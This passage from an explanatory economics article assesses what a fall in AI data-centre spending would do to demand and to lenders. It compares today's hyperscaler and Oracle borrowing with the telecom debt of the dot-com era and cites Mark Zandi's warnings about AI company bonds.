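If data-centre spending rose to 3% of GDP and then fell back to 1% over two years, the fall would directly remove about one percentage point of demand a year. Some of that loss would fall on foreign chip factories instead of the US economy. Builders and equipment suppliers would still lose work, and some would have trouble repaying loans that have no formal connection to AI.

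Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics has argued that debt makes the current boom more dangerous than the dot-com one. He pointed out that dot-com companies relied on shares and venture capital, so when they failed, their shareholders bore most of the losses. Technology companies were already selling more bonds in 2025 than in the late 1990s, even after adjusting for inflation, according to *Borrowing by AI companies represents a 'mounting potential threat'* (Paoli, 2025).

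That is true of the internet companies but not of the telecom companies that built the networks. Many telecom companies borrowed heavily, and WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt in 2002. Most of today's largest borrowers are much stronger, because Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have profitable businesses that predate the AI boom. Their shareholders would lose a great deal before their bondholders lost anything. Oracle and the smaller cloud companies look more like the telecom borrowers, since they depend on future demand to repay their debts.

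Lenders may also recover less if an AI project fails. Much of the fibre laid in the 1990s is still in use, whereas AI chips could become uncompetitive within a few years, as George Calhoun of the Stevens Institute of Technology told Fortune. This mainly affects loans secured by chips rather than buildings.

Zandi thought the AI companies' debts could quickly become a problem if the companies disappointed investors and their share prices fell, though he didn't expect the borrowing itself to bring them down. November's fall in share prices was too short to test this properly. Hyperscalers had sold more than twice as many bonds in 2026 as in the year he gave his warning, so a longer fall would now put far more debt at risk.
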